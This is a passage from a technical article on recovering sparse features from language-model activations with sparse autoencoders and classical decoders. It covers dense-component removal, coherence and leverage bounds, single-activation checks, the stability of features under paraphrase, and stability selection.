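| Projected out, atoms rescaled | Fails at every t | 3 |
| Projected out, atoms not rescaled | No limit | 1 or 2 (tied) |
| Halved, atoms not rescaled | 1.45 | 3 |

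Halving the axis cuts the error's inner product with atom 3 to a quarter, so the tolerable error is four times as large. Feature 3 remains detectable, as it does here for any weight above about 0.12. The best weight in practice depends on how strong the dense component is compared with the features that overlap it.

Tasissa and colleagues use a related program that minimises the squared length of the dense part plus ‖z‖₁, subject to an exact fit. They prove that it recovers both parts under assumptions about random measurements. But the program has no adjustable weight between its two terms, so the result depends on the units of the activation. In the running example, it adds atom 3 once t exceeds 0.12, because attributing some of the dense part to that atom lowers the total. A large dense component therefore needs a much smaller penalty on its squared length.

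These methods assume that one knows the dense directions. Chernozhukov, Hansen and Liao (2015), in *A lava attack on the recovery of sums of dense and sparse signals*, treat a different case, in which the dense part consists of many small coefficients on the same atoms. This resembles the tail of weak features. Their estimator, lava, solves

minimise ‖x − D(b + z)‖₂² + λ₂‖b‖₂² + λ₁‖z‖₁ over b and z,

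where b is the dense part of the code and z the sparse part. With perpendicular atoms, z has a nonzero coefficient only where an atom's score exceeds λ₁(1 + λ₂)/(2λ₂). At λ₁ = 0.5 and λ₂ = 1 that cutoff is 0.5. An atom with score 1 gets 0.5 in z and 0.25 in b, and one with score 0.3 gets only 0.15 in b. Refitting the selected atoms afterwards removes the shrinkage. The elastic net uses the same two penalties but applies both to a single code, so it does not separate weak features from strong ones.

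With ideal penalties, lava predicts at least as well as either the LASSO or a pure squared penalty. But Chernozhukov and colleagues point out that it can recover only the sum b + z, because many pairs of b and z give the same sum. An atom's presence in z therefore shows that its score is high relative to the chosen penalties, but does not prove that the atom belongs to a separate sparse part.

If we eliminate b from the objective, lava also becomes a reweighted LASSO. A principal direction of the dictionary with singular value s gets the weight λ₂/(s² + λ₂), so errors count least in directions where many atoms cluster. Spectral deconfounding, which Ćevid, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2018) proposed in *Spectral Deconfounding via Perturbed Sparse Linear Models*, changes the singular values directly. Its Trim transform works as follows:

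1. Compute the singular values of D and the corresponding directions in activation space.
2. Choose a cap, and scale down each direction whose singular value exceeds it, so that the value equals the cap.
3. Apply the same scaling to the activation, then run the LASSO.

In the running example, the squared singular values are 1.57, 1 and 0.43. Capping the largest at 1 lowers θ(S) from 0.8 to 0.56 and raises the largest error that the LASSO tolerates from 0.12 to 0.20. For OMP, that limit rises only from 0.36 to 0.37. The capping does not use the direction of the dense component.

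Under certain assumptions, Ćevid and colleagues prove that the LASSO's coefficient error after trimming shrinks at the same rate as it would without a dense disturbance. This result does not guarantee that the LASSO finds the correct support. Trimming works only if the dense component lies mainly where the dictionary has large singular values. This condition is plausible for a standard SAE with many tiles, but not for a dictionary trained with a bypass, because such a dictionary has few atoms in those directions.

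### Choosing how many directions to remove

Leaving out a few tokens is sometimes enough. Excluding the first position of each passage lowers PC1's share of the variance from 97% to 4% in GPT-2 and from 97% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B. In Gemma 2 2B, excluding all special tokens lowers it from 77% to 15%. Pythia 1.4B and Qwen 2.5 7B stay at 92% and 99.7%, so they need another remedy. Whether a remedy is needed also depends on the layer. At the final layer of Pythia 1.4B, PC1 holds only 11% of the variance, 96% of the top atoms already have a match, and the bypass brings no benefit.

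If a dense component remains, one can get a rough idea of how many directions to consider from the eigenvalues of the activations' covariance, then increase the rank until the result stops improving. Delisle and Tan did this for Pythia 160M, measuring the share of the top 50 atoms that had a match.

| Principal components removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50 atoms matched | 4% | 86% | 90% | 84% | 80% | 74% | 84% |

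Almost all of the gain came from the first component. This sweep used only two training runs per setting, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

Removing one direction also seems to lose little information. Delisle and Tan trained classifiers on the activations of eight models for four text tasks, and removing PC1 changed the average accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points. Removing a larger subspace seems riskier, because the rank-24 component contains topic information. A new classifier trained on the other 2,280 dimensions might still recover the topic, but a decoder that projects out the subspace and uses the old atoms may miss features that depend on that subspace.

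The loss is easy to estimate for each atom. Projecting out r of d dimensions removes on average r/d of a random atom's squared length, or about 1% for 24 of 2,304 dimensions. Atoms that lose more than half of their squared length are at risk, because their features score less than half as much as before. If the text that activates these atoms shows that they respond to specific, rare content, a smaller rank or a partial weight would be safer.

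*Shaped SAEs* (Delafrooz Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow, 2026) ranks directions by their influence on the model's final layer rather than by their variance. It measures how strongly a small change along each direction affects that layer, averaged over 1,000 prompts. For Gemma 2 2B, it keeps the 1,536 most influential directions and discards the other 768. Simple classifiers that could use only a few features did better on these reduced activations than on the originals. The paper's new type of SAE improved only slightly, and only when it could use very few features.

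This criterion suits directions to be discarded permanently, but the bypass later restores the influential direction it removes. Delafrooz Noroozi and colleagues warn that the discarded directions may still carry meaning. An average over prompts can hide a direction that matters only in rare contexts, which are where a sparse feature would matter. Removing a third of the dimensions also shortens a typical atom to about 0.82 of its length, making every feature harder to separate from its neighbours.

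After decoding, the removed part can reveal features that the projection hid. For each token, we compute Uᵀ(x − Dẑ), the strength left along each dense direction, and compare each value with its usual range. In the running example, suppose t is normally close to 0.3. If only feature 3 is active, with strength 1, the decoder wrongly returns atoms 1 and 2, but the value along the third axis rises to about 1.1. We can then decode that token again without the projection.

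## Checking whether the guarantees apply to a given dictionary

Even after a dense component is removed, the recovery theorems apply only if the dictionary's atoms are distinct enough. At the sizes used for language models, no dictionary meets the conditions that cover every combination of features. A useful check must therefore test typical combinations or the particular activation.

### The lowest possible coherence

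The simplest theorems for the LASSO and OMP require μ < 1/(2k − 1), but μ has a positive lower bound when there are more atoms than dimensions. The rank argument that limited an encoder's weights gives the same limit for DᵀD, called the Welch bound. For 16,384 atoms in 2,304 dimensions, this bound is 0.0193, so 2k − 1 must be less than 51.8 and the theorems cover at most 26 active features. SAEs commonly use about 60, and covering that many with the same number of atoms would take at least 7,600 dimensions.

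Actual dictionaries do much worse than the bound. The theorems cover at most four active features when the atoms are random, and at most one when an SAE has a pair of nearly opposite atoms.

A dictionary that fails the condition may still decode well, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. It covers the worst-case support and strengths. The running example fails it, yet OMP selects the right atoms until t reaches 0.36.

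### Measurements on trained dictionaries

*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) tests two other sufficient conditions on SAEs designed with them in mind. Each atom in these SAEs has only a few nonzero entries, in randomly chosen coordinates. If the atoms in every small set together have nonzero entries in many different coordinates, and each atom spreads its weight evenly over its nonzero entries, then no two k-sparse codes give the same activation. A stricter version of this condition guarantees that OMP finds the support.

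Mendoza-Smith trained these SAEs on Pythia 70M, with 4,096 atoms in 512 dimensions, and searched for sets of atoms that shared many coordinates. Both conditions failed at every setting. On the same dictionaries, OMP's reconstruction error was 15–25% lower than the trained encoder's.

Some of these failures were unavoidable. With k = 64, the uniqueness condition concerns sets of 128 atoms. If each atom has 50 nonzero entries, a set has 6,400 nonzero entries in 512 coordinates, so the number of distinct coordinates is at most 8% of the number of entries. The condition requires more than 50%, so no dictionary of this size and sparsity can meet it. The failed conditions are therefore not evidence about how well these dictionaries decode. OMP may also have reached its low reconstruction error with the wrong atoms.

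Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, looked for guaranteed failures instead of missing guarantees. Their measure is the leverage of an atom,

hᵢ = dᵢᵀ(DDᵀ)⁻¹dᵢ,

which averages d/m over the dictionary. Other atoms can reproduce an atom of low leverage using small coefficients. With enough active features, some weighted average of activations that contain feature i then equals a weighted average of activations that do not. A linear readout with a cutoff would have to place the same point on both sides of the cutoff, so it must get at least one of these activations wrong. If hᵢ ≤ ½, this happens at the latest when

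k ≥ 1 + √((m − 1)hᵢ / (1 − hᵢ)).

This formula was applied to 40 released matrices: 24 SAE dictionaries and 16 weight matrices from inside a language model. Failure became guaranteed at between 13 and 45 active features, depending on the matrix. In every case, this was 4 to 40 fewer active features than for a random dictionary of the same shape.

Under the best linear readout, the mean squared cross-talk for the released matrices was up to 20% above the theoretical minimum. For SAEs trained on a randomly initialised copy of a small model, it was within 0.7% of the minimum. The excess seems to come from what the language model has learned, although this comparison rests on a single pair of models.

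Borobia and colleagues note that the failures concern the worst combination of features, treat each feature as either present or absent, and apply only to linear readouts, not to OMP or the LASSO. They also note that atoms that are never active affect the leverage of the others, and they did not test whether a dictionary that fails earlier is less useful in practice.

The thresholds also mean little without the comparison to random dictionaries. In any dictionary of 16,384 atoms in 2,304 dimensions, some atom has a leverage of at most 0.14, so a linear readout must fail on some combination of 53 features. But with random atoms, a one-pass encoder finds about 58 of 60 features on a typical support, according to the earlier estimate.

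### An exact worst-case test for one-pass encoders

For one kind of encoder, a failed test does prove that some support is out of reach. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, consider a ReLU encoder whose weights equal the atoms and whose biases are free. All active features have strength 1, and there is no residual error. The test for up to k active features has three steps:

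1. For each atom, add up its k largest positive inner products with other atoms. This is the highest score the atom can get while inactive.
2. Add up the absolute values of its k − 1 most negative inner products. One minus this sum is the lowest score the atom can get while active.
3. Check that the two sums together are below 1 for every atom.

If the condition holds, some bias separates the two cases for each atom, and the encoder recovers every support of up to k features. Otherwise, no choice of biases can do so. The test needs only the matrix DᵀD, with each row sorted.

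In practice, strengths vary and activations have a residual error e. If strengths lie between z_min and 1, the dictionary passes if the two sums total less than z_min − 2‖Dᵀe‖∞. In the running example with k = 2, the total for atom 3 is 0.8, so the dictionary passes when all strengths are 1. It fails if strengths can be as low as 0.5, because a bias that keeps atom 3 inactive when features 1 and 2 are both at full strength also excludes feature 3 when it is present at half strength.

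For a dictionary that reached the Welch bound at the sizes above, the guarantees would apply with up to 26 active features. A direct estimate for random atoms gives a limit of about six.

### Guarantees for random supports

When the support is random, the overlaps between the active atoms and an absent one mostly cancel, so the number of active features a decoder can handle grows like d/ln m instead of √d.

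Candès and Plan (2008), in *Near-ideal model selection by ℓ1 minimization*, proved such a result for the LASSO. They assume that every support of size k is equally likely and that each active coefficient is positive or negative with equal probability. The dictionary must satisfy

μ ≤ A₀/ln m and k ≤ c₀m / (‖D‖² ln m),

where ‖D‖² is the largest eigenvalue of DDᵀ. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in each dimension and λ = 2σ√(2 ln m), the LASSO then finds the correct support with high probability, provided that every strength exceeds 8σ√(2 ln m).

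Since ‖D‖² is at least m/d, the second condition allows at most 237c₀ features at the sizes above. Candès and Plan do not give values for A₀ and c₀, so nobody can use the theorem to certify a particular dictionary. *Sharp Support Recovery from Noisy Random Measurements by L1 minimization* (2011) shows that with Gaussian dictionaries the LASSO fails on most supports above the earlier limit of about 119 features, even without noise, so c₀ cannot exceed ½. The strength condition is also demanding. It requires a strength of 2.8a in the 60-feature example, although stricter conditions on the dictionary and on k could bring this close to 0.36a.

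Computing ‖D‖² is still worthwhile because a dense component can inflate it. If a tenth of the atoms have cosine 0.3 to one common direction, ‖D‖² is at least 147 instead of 7.1, and the limit falls from 237c₀ features to about 11c₀.

Other average-case results do come with explicit constants. Ivanitskiy and colleagues give one for their encoder, assuming each feature is active independently with the same probability. Unlike Vompa's theorem, their result treats the dictionary as fixed and only the support as random. *Submatrices with non-uniformly selected random supports and insights into sparse approximation* (Ruetz and Schnass, 2020) builds on Tropp's finding that, under mild conditions on the dictionary, the atoms in most randomly chosen sets are nearly perpendicular to one another. The table shows how many active features each result covers for a dictionary of 16,384 atoms in 2,304 dimensions.

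| Result | Supports covered | Best possible dictionary | Random atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence theorems for the LASSO and OMP | All | 26 | 4 |
| Exact test of Ivanitskiy and colleagues | All, with equal strengths and no error | 26 | About 6 |
| Average-case theorem of Ivanitskiy and colleagues | Random, with equal strengths, no error and 1% failures | 12 | None |
| Ruetz and Schnass, near-perpendicular active atoms | Random | 6 | None |
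| Candès and Plan | Random, with random signs and strong features | Unknown | Unknown, at most 119 |

At this size, the average-case theorems with explicit constants guarantee recovery of fewer features than the worst-case ones. Even for the best possible dictionary, the theorem by Ivanitskiy and colleagues would guarantee more than the exact test only above about 8,000 dimensions. The direct estimates in earlier sections, in which OMP found all 60 features among random atoms, are less rigorous but probably closer to what happens on a typical support.

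### Do real features occur together at random?

Some features are far more common than others, so supports are not uniformly random. Ruetz and Schnass allow each atom its own probability pⱼ of being active. Their bound depends on the largest value, over all atoms i, of

Σ pⱼ(dᵢ · dⱼ)², with the sum over all j ≠ i.

If features are active independently with strength 1, this sum is roughly the variance of the cross-talk on atom i. It is easy to compute from the dictionary and the measured frequencies, and it shows that common atoms need to overlap less with other atoms than rare atoms do.

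Dependence between features is a harder problem. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* reports that atoms representing different values of one continuous concept, such as temperature or colour, tend to be active together or to exclude each other. The researchers could group atoms by concept from these patterns alone, which would not be possible if the features were independent. On synthetic data, the groups matched the true concepts.

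Even one group of correlated atoms can cause errors. Suppose five of 60 active atoms belong to a group whose members all have inner product 0.3 with one another, and a sixth member is inactive. If all strengths equal a, the inactive atom gets a score of 1.5a from its group, whereas the highest cross-talk on a random support was 0.71a. Active atoms outside the group score only about a, so a TopK encoder would select the inactive atom ahead of most of them.

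Mendoza-Smith's measurements give a rough idea of how much more real supports overlap than they would by chance. For atoms with seven nonzero entries each, the 64 atoms active on a typical token had 36% fewer distinct coordinates than nonzero entries, compared with an expected 33% or so for 64 atoms picked at random. The difference is small, but it ignores the sizes of the entries, and part of it may come from the encoder, which can select an absent atom because it overlaps with active ones.

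Some theorems require less randomness in the support. *Conditioning of incoherent sub-dictionaries sampled from a coherent dictionary* (Schnass, 2026) studies dictionaries with many similar atoms. If each of 16,384 atoms had ten close neighbours, a random support of 60 atoms would contain about one close pair on average, and the strengths of those two atoms would be poorly determined. Schnass proves that supports of size up to order d/ln m are usually well conditioned if close pairs are never active together. This assumption suits the nearly opposite atoms that represent the two signs of one quantity, but not neighbouring atoms that represent a continuous concept, which are often active together.

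Even when the support is well-conditioned, selection can fail because an absent atom can still resemble an active one. *Random Subdictionaries and Coherence Conditions for Sparse Signal Recovery* (2013) therefore adds a condition on how strongly atoms outside the support overlap with those inside it. *Conditioning of Random Block Subdictionaries with Applications to Block-Sparse Recovery and Regression* (2013) lets whole groups of atoms be active together, as long as the groups are chosen at random. *Where is Randomness Needed to Break the Square-Root Bottleneck?* (2010) allows any combination of active atoms within one large set whose members overlap very little, as long as the remaining active atoms are chosen at random.

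One can test the assumption for a particular dictionary by comparing the supports that a decoder returns on real text with artificial supports that include each atom independently at its observed frequency. If the highest cross-talk on inactive atoms is much higher for the real supports, the average-case guarantees are too optimistic. Repeating the test with several decoders helps because TopK tends to select similar atoms together, while OMP tends to avoid this.

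### Checking a single activation

A researcher who has decoded one activation can also ask whether the theory supports that particular result. Let Ŝ be the returned support. The check uses the LASSO conditions derived earlier:

1. Refit the strengths on Ŝ by least squares, giving ẑ and the fitted residual r.
2. Find the largest correlation c = max |dⱼ · r| over the atoms outside Ŝ.
3. Compute θ(Ŝ) from the matrix D_Ŝ†D. For 60 atoms this takes about as much work as 60 encoder passes.
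4. Check that some λ satisfies

c / (1 − θ(Ŝ)) < λ < min over i in Ŝ of |ẑᵢ| / |((D_ŜᵀD_Ŝ)⁻¹s)ᵢ|,

where s lists the signs of the refitted strengths. The check fails if θ(Ŝ) ≥ 1. The lower limit keeps the outside atoms out, and the upper limit keeps every selected atom in.

The check works because we can observe r. If Ŝ is the true support S, then r equals (I − P_S)e, the only part of the residual error that matters for excluding other atoms. The slack 1 − θ(Ŝ) also reveals problems that average measures miss. Borobia and colleagues point out that a dictionary made of two copies of the same set of perpendicular atoms has perfectly even leverage, although no decoder can tell a feature from its copy. Any support that contains only one atom of a pair has θ(Ŝ) ≥ 1 and so fails the check.

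The check can also fail when the support is right. In the 60-feature example, θ(S) is about 1.4, so the check fails, yet the LASSO can still select all the true atoms. Using the actual signs instead of the worst-case signs removes this problem, but the check then becomes the LASSO's optimality test, which every LASSO solution passes. That version is therefore informative only for supports from a different decoder, such as an SAE's encoder.

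### Why the check is circular

The check treats Ŝ as the true support and r as the remaining error, then tests whether the LASSO would find Ŝ. If Ŝ is wrong, r is not the true error, but the check can still pass.

This happens in the running example at t = 0.4, where OMP returns atoms 1 and 3 although features 1 and 2 are active.

| t | Support checked | c | θ | λ must be above | λ must be below | Result |
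|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | {1, 2}, true | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.21 | 0.50 | Passes |
| 0.4 | {1, 3}, false | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.88 | Passes |
| 0.4 | {1, 2}, true | 0.33 | 0.80 | 1.65 | 0.50 | Fails |

At t = 0.4, the false support passes and the true one fails. The false support also leaves a shorter residual (0.28 versus 0.40), so comparing the two fits would not reveal the mistake.

Two codes can also fit the same activation exactly. Ivanitskiy and colleagues represent red, green and blue by three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. A dark red with strengths (1/3, 0, 0) has the same activation as a salmon colour with strengths (1, 2/3, 2/3). The support {red} passes the check with a residual of zero and θ = 0.5, whichever colour was present. We can choose dark red over salmon only by assuming that few features are active.

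Ruling out other supports requires a condition on every set of 2k atoms. Suppose that two codes with at most k atoms each reconstruct x to within b. Then ‖D(z − z′)‖₂ ≤ 2b, and the codes differ by at most

2b / √(1 − δ_2k).

Any feature stronger than this limit in one code must also appear in the other. Computing δ_2k would mean examining every set of 120 atoms, which is infeasible. Even if all the atoms in those sets were perpendicular, the limit in the 60-feature example would be 7.7a, too high to cover any feature there, since each has strength a.

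## Judging which selected features to rely on

A support can pass every check on the dictionary and still contain false features, but a researcher can measure how easily each selected feature drops out when the activation, the decoder or the dictionary changes slightly. Features that drop out easily are weak evidence about the network. Those that stay are better evidence but not proof, because an error that consistently resembles the same atom also causes that atom to be selected consistently.

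### How small a change can swap two features

TopK selects feature i over feature j when its score, sᵢ = wᵢ·x + bᵢ, is the higher of the two. Adding a perturbation δ to the activation changes the gap between the scores by (wᵢ − wⱼ)·δ, which is at most ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖₂‖δ‖₂ in size. The two features can therefore swap places only if

‖δ‖₂ ≥ (sᵢ − sⱼ) / ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖₂.

Feature i loses its place only if a rejected feature overtakes it, so it stays selected under any perturbation shorter than the smallest distance at which some rejected feature j ties with it. If a ReLU follows the selection, the score must also stay positive, so the perturbation must also be shorter than sᵢ/‖wᵢ‖₂. For a JumpReLU encoder, the distance is the amount by which the score exceeds the learned threshold, divided by ‖wᵢ‖₂.

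In the running example with t = 0.1, the encoder whose weights remove all cross-talk gives scores of 0.95, 0.45 and 0.12, so TopK with k = 2 correctly selects features 1 and 2. The weights for features 2 and 3 are (0, 1, −0.485) and (0, 0, 1.21), which are 1.97 apart. Their scores differ by 0.33, so a perturbation must be at least 0.33/1.97 = 0.17 long to replace feature 2 with feature 3. Replacing feature 1 takes a perturbation at least 0.42 long.

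This distance assumes that the perturbation is in the worst direction. In the 60-feature example, with nearly perpendicular weights of length 1, a perturbation of length 0.07a can close a gap of 0.1a. A perturbation in a random direction would need to be about 48 times as long, or 3.4a, for its typical effect to match the gap. But the gap also closes if the competing feature's strength increases by only 0.1a. A feature selected by a thin margin is therefore vulnerable mainly to changes in other features, not to evenly spread noise.

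### When a LASSO support stays the same

For the LASSO, the margin of an unselected atom is λ − |dⱼ·r|, the amount by which its correlation with the residual falls short of the penalty. In *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding*, Sulam, Muthukumar and Arora (2020) set aside the s atoms with the smallest margins and call the smallest margin among the rest the encoder gap. They prove that if the gap exceeds 2ν, no perturbation of length up to ν can bring any of the remaining atoms into the code, and the code changes by at most ν/√(1 − δ_s). If s is larger than the number of selected atoms, a few borderline atoms can enter or leave the code without affecting the guarantee for the others.

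The factor of 2 comes from adding the change in the activation to the change in its fit, but a gap above ν is enough. The LASSO residual r is the point closest to x among all vectors whose correlation with every atom is at most λ. These vectors form a convex set, and projecting two points onto a convex set never moves them further apart. Changing x by ν therefore changes r, and its correlation with any atom, by at most ν.

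Computing δ_s is infeasible for a large dictionary, but it isn't needed for a single activation. If the s atoms are exactly the selected ones, the smallest eigenvalue λ_min of D_ŜᵀD_Ŝ can replace 1 − δ_s. The support then stays the same if every unselected atom has a margin above ν and every selected coefficient exceeds ν/√λ_min. In the running example with t = 0.05 and λ = 0.4, atom 3 has a margin of 0.039 and the weaker selected coefficient is 0.1, so no perturbation shorter than 0.039 changes the support. At λ = 0.45, the limits set by the margin and the weaker coefficient are both about 0.05. A higher penalty would widen the margin further, but feature 2's coefficient would then set the limit.

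The dictionary can change too, for example when someone continues training it. Mehta and Gray (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Predictive Sparse Coding*, consider an activation of length at most 1 and a second dictionary D̃ with ‖D − D̃‖₂ ≤ ε, where the norm is the largest factor by which the difference can stretch a code. If all but s atoms have margins above τ, those atoms stay out of the new code as long as

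ε ≤ τ²λ/43.

If every selected coefficient also exceeds τ and every unselected atom has a margin above τ, the support stays the same for dictionary changes up to a limit proportional to τ instead of τ². Both limits are too small to be usable in the 60-feature example. With the example scaled to length 1, λ = 0.6a and τ = 0.1a, they are about 2 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁵, while the dictionary's norm is at least 2.7. The theorems show that margins protect a code against small changes to the dictionary, but they don't show that a code would be preserved after retraining.

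### What rewording does to the selected features

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, tested margins against a change that occurs in practice, paraphrasing. They define a feature's sensitivity as the probability that a feature active on a text stays active when the text is paraphrased.

GPT-4o wrote two paraphrases of each of 150 short texts, and 295 pairs remained after the researchers checked by hand that the meaning was the same. They ran both texts of each pair through GPT-2 small and averaged the layer 8 activations over the tokens to get one vector per text. For the main evaluation, they used 148 pairs and grouped features by how often they were active, counting those active on 0.5–5% of a separate sample as rare.

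They then trained TopK SAEs with three dictionary sizes and three values of k, using three random seeds for each combination. The results below are averaged over the dictionary sizes.

| Active features k | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of rare features | 0.645 | 0.591 | 0.497 |
| Inputs with a gap below 0.01 at the cutoff | 10% | 27% | 54% |

Over the same range, the reconstruction error of the largest dictionary fell from 1.35 to 0.89. Dictionary size had little effect on average sensitivity, which was between 0.570 and 0.589 for the three sizes. A higher k thus improved the fit but made rare features less dependable, as one would expect if many of the extra slots hold weak features or fit the residual. However, the comparison does not follow the same features across settings, because each SAE learns its own features and its activation frequencies determine which ones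 count as rare.

An active feature's margin above the cutoff predicted whether it would drop out. Huang and colleagues divided the selected features of an SAE with 12,288 atoms and k = 128 into eight groups. The table shows four of them.

| Margin above the cutoff | Share that dropped out |
|---|---|
| Below 0.16 | 94.1% |
| 0.56–0.88 | 67.7% |
| 1.3–2.1 | 20.3% |
| Above 4.5 | 0.6% |

They also measured the AUROC, the probability that a feature that dropped out had a smaller margin than one that stayed. It was 0.728 at layer 8 and between 0.747 and 0.850 at six other layers. The groups in the table would imply about 0.90, so the two measurements probably cover different features. The table has almost exactly 128 features for each of the 295 pairs, so it seems to include common features and some with negative scores, which the ReLU had already set to zero. The 94.1% figure should therefore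 not be read as the dropout rate of rare, active features.

The pattern also appeared in a JumpReLU SAE from Gemma Scope, where 61.8% of the features nearest their thresholds dropped out, compared with 1.5% of those farthest away.

### Repairing the order at the cutoff

One possible remedy is to train the SAE to leave a wider gap at the cutoff. When Huang and colleagues did this, the share of inputs with a gap below 0.01 halved, but the reconstruction error quadrupled and the sensitivity of rare features fell by 15.6 points.

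A training term that acts on the ranking of the features worked better. If a feature is active on the original text, the term pushes its score on the paraphrase above those of the eight atoms just below the cutoff. On 1,712 new pairs, this raised the sensitivity of rare features by 8.83 points, from 0.467 to 0.555, while the reconstruction error rose only from 0.880 to 0.888. The gain was only 1.7 points for Qwen 2.5 1.5B, and sensitivity fell slightly for Gemma 2 9B.

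It is less clear that the repair made features track meaning better. As a control, the researchers measured how often features active on one text were also active on a paraphrase of an unrelated text. The repair raised this share from 45% to 51%, almost as much as it raised retention on the true paraphrase, from 69% to 76%. Most of the improvement could therefore come from features becoming active more readily on any text. The control also limits what can be concluded from the original figures, because a rare feature's survival under paraphrase is only modest evidence that it represents the shared meaning.

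### Why a paraphrase is not pure noise

A paraphrase keeps a text's meaning but changes its words, syntax and tokenization, which are what some features represent. A feature that responds to the word "often" should become inactive if the paraphrase uses "frequently" instead. Huang and colleagues therefore treat sensitivity as a measure of reliability and leave open whether the lost features represented meaningful concepts.

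Rewording also adds some features and removes others, which moves the activation along feature directions. This can change the order at the cutoff more than random noise of the same length would. Far more than half of the features just above the cutoff dropped out, whereas at most half would have if their margins were as likely to rise as to fall. Selection explains at least part of this. With thousands of candidates, many of those just above the cutoff are there because their scores on the first text happened to be unusually high, and those scores return to normal on a second text.

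Averaging over tokens is another difference from ordinary use. A mean of up to 64 activations contains weak traces of many features, so more features may lie near the cutoff than on a single token. The ranking by margin probably holds for single tokens too, but the dropout rates may differ.

### Tests for a single activation

Adding residuals from other tokens perturbs an activation more neutrally than a paraphrase does. One adds the fitted residual of a randomly chosen token to the activation, decodes again, and repeats this a hundred times or more. An atom's selection frequency is the share of runs in which the decoder selects it.

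Suppose that in the 60-feature example, OMP stops when no correlation exceeds 0.5a, and the added residuals have length 3.9a and random directions. Each residual changes an atom's score by about 0.08a. The selection frequencies are then roughly as follows.

| Atom | Original score | Selection frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Typical true feature | a | Practically 100% |
| Weak true feature | 0.55a | 73% |
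| False atom at cosine 0.2 to a dense component | 0.77a | Over 99.9% |

The test distinguishes strong scores from weak ones, but it cannot show which atoms are true because every run still contains the original error. Replacing the activation's residual instead of adding to it does not help, because that treats every selected atom as true.

To test a particular atom j, one needs to know what score it gets when its feature is absent. This takes a set of texts in which the feature should not occur:

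1. Decode these texts with atom j removed from the dictionary, so that the residuals keep anything that resembles it.
2. Record the inner product of each residual with dⱼ.
3. Compare these values with the atom's score on the activation in question, after fitting the other selected atoms.

In the last row of the table, the dense component would also give atom j a score of about 0.77a on the comparison texts, so selecting atom j would not be evidence of a feature. The test depends on choosing comparison texts that lack the feature, which is easier for "infectious mononucleosis" than for an abstract property.

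Another option is to compare decoders. In the running example at t = 0.2, OMP selects atoms 1 and 2, while the LASSO brings in atom 3 before atom 2. This disagreement correctly suggests that the second feature is doubtful. But at t = 0.4, OMP, an exact search for the best pair, the LASSO with λ = 0.8 and TopK with either set of weights all make the same mistake and select atoms 1 and 3. Decoders that use the same dictionary can share errors, so disagreement between them is more informative than agreement.

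With TopK or OMP, varying k shows only each atom's rank, because a larger k keeps every atom selected at a smaller k and adds more. Varying k is more useful with decoders that can revise earlier choices, such as CoSaMP, or with SAEs trained separately at different values of k.

### Planting a known feature

One can test a decoder on real activations, even though nobody knows their true codes, by adding a known feature to them. The test adds αdⱼ to many real activations for which the decoder did not select atom j, and records how often the decoder then selects j at each strength α. The decoder has to detect the added feature among real features and real errors, which no synthetic dataset fully reproduces.

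In the 60-feature example, the TopK cutoff is about 0.67a, and cross-talk and residual error together disturb a score by about 0.18a, so TopK should find a planted feature 90% of the time only if its strength is at least about 0.9a. OMP with a cutoff of 0.5a should reach 90% at about 0.6a, because it has already removed most of the other features. At a strength of 0.7a, OMP should find the feature on 99% of activations and TopK on 57%. If a feature would have been weaker than the strength at which the decoder finds 90% of planted features, its absence from the support is not evidence that the network did not represent it.

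The same runs show whether planting one atom makes the decoder add others or drop features it had selected. An atom that often appears alongside the planted one is probably a false selection whenever the planted feature is strong.

Planting the atom itself is the easiest case for the decoder, because a real feature may point in a slightly different direction and usually occurs with related features. A harder test is to plant the difference between the activations for two texts that differ only in that feature. Neither test measures how often the decoder selects an atom whose feature is absent, so the comparison with texts that lack the feature is still needed.

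### Stability selection and its error bound

*Stability Selection* (Meinshausen and Bühlmann, 2008) turned selection frequencies into a statistical method with a guarantee, designed for choosing relevant variables from a sample of independent observations. The method runs the LASSO or another selection method on about a hundred random subsamples, each half the size of the data. It keeps the variables selected in at least a fraction π of the subsamples, with π typically between 0.6 and 0.9.

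One test of ranking features by selection frequency used 115 bacterial samples with measurements for 4,088 genes. Shuffling the values of all but six genes made the other 4,082 irrelevant. The LASSO with λ chosen by cross-validation selected 14 of the irrelevant genes. The four genes with the highest selection frequency were all among the six unshuffled ones.

The guarantee limits the expected number V of false selections:

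E(V) ≤ q² / ((2π − 1)p),

where p is the number of variables and q the average number that the method selects from a subsample. The proof compares disjoint halves of the data. If the method treats all irrelevant variables alike and does no worse than guessing, it selects any one of them from a random half with probability at most q/p. Disjoint halves are independent, so it selects the variable from both with probability at most (q/p)². A variable with selection frequency π appears in both halves of a pair at least 2π − 1 of the time. Markov's inequality then limits the probability that an irrelevant variable gets this far to (q/p)²/(2π − 1), and adding this up over at most p variables gives the bound.

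The bound's assumptions fail for a single activation. If they held, the bound would be 0.27 false selections per activation with 16,384 atoms, q = 60 and π = 0.9.

The formula needs many independent observations, but there is only one activation. Decoding from random halves of its 2,304 coordinates does not provide them, because the coordinates share the same residual error. If the error resembles an atom, it usually does so in both halves, and the probability of selecting that atom in both is then close to that of selecting it in one. Halving the coordinates also lowers the LASSO's limit for random atoms from about 119 active features to about 59, just below the 60 in the example. Decoding the activation again with added residuals does not create independent observations either.

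The assumption that the method treats all irrelevant variables alike also fails, because an absent atom near an active atom or a dense component is much more likely to enter the code than other absent atoms. Meinshausen and Bühlmann called this assumption stronger than one would wish, though the bound held up well in their tests on real data.

Shah and Samworth's version, in *Variable selection with error control* (2011), always uses pairs of disjoint halves. *Loss-guided Stability Selection* (2022) notes that its bounds do not require irrelevant variables to be treated equally or the selection method to perform no worse than random guessing. However, the bounds limit the number of selected variables that have a low selection probability, which can differ from the number of false ones. An atom that resembles the residual error has a high selection probability, so the bounds do not cover it.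 For a single activation, selection frequencies are therefore useful for ranking features but do not provide an error rate.

### Varying the penalties instead of the data

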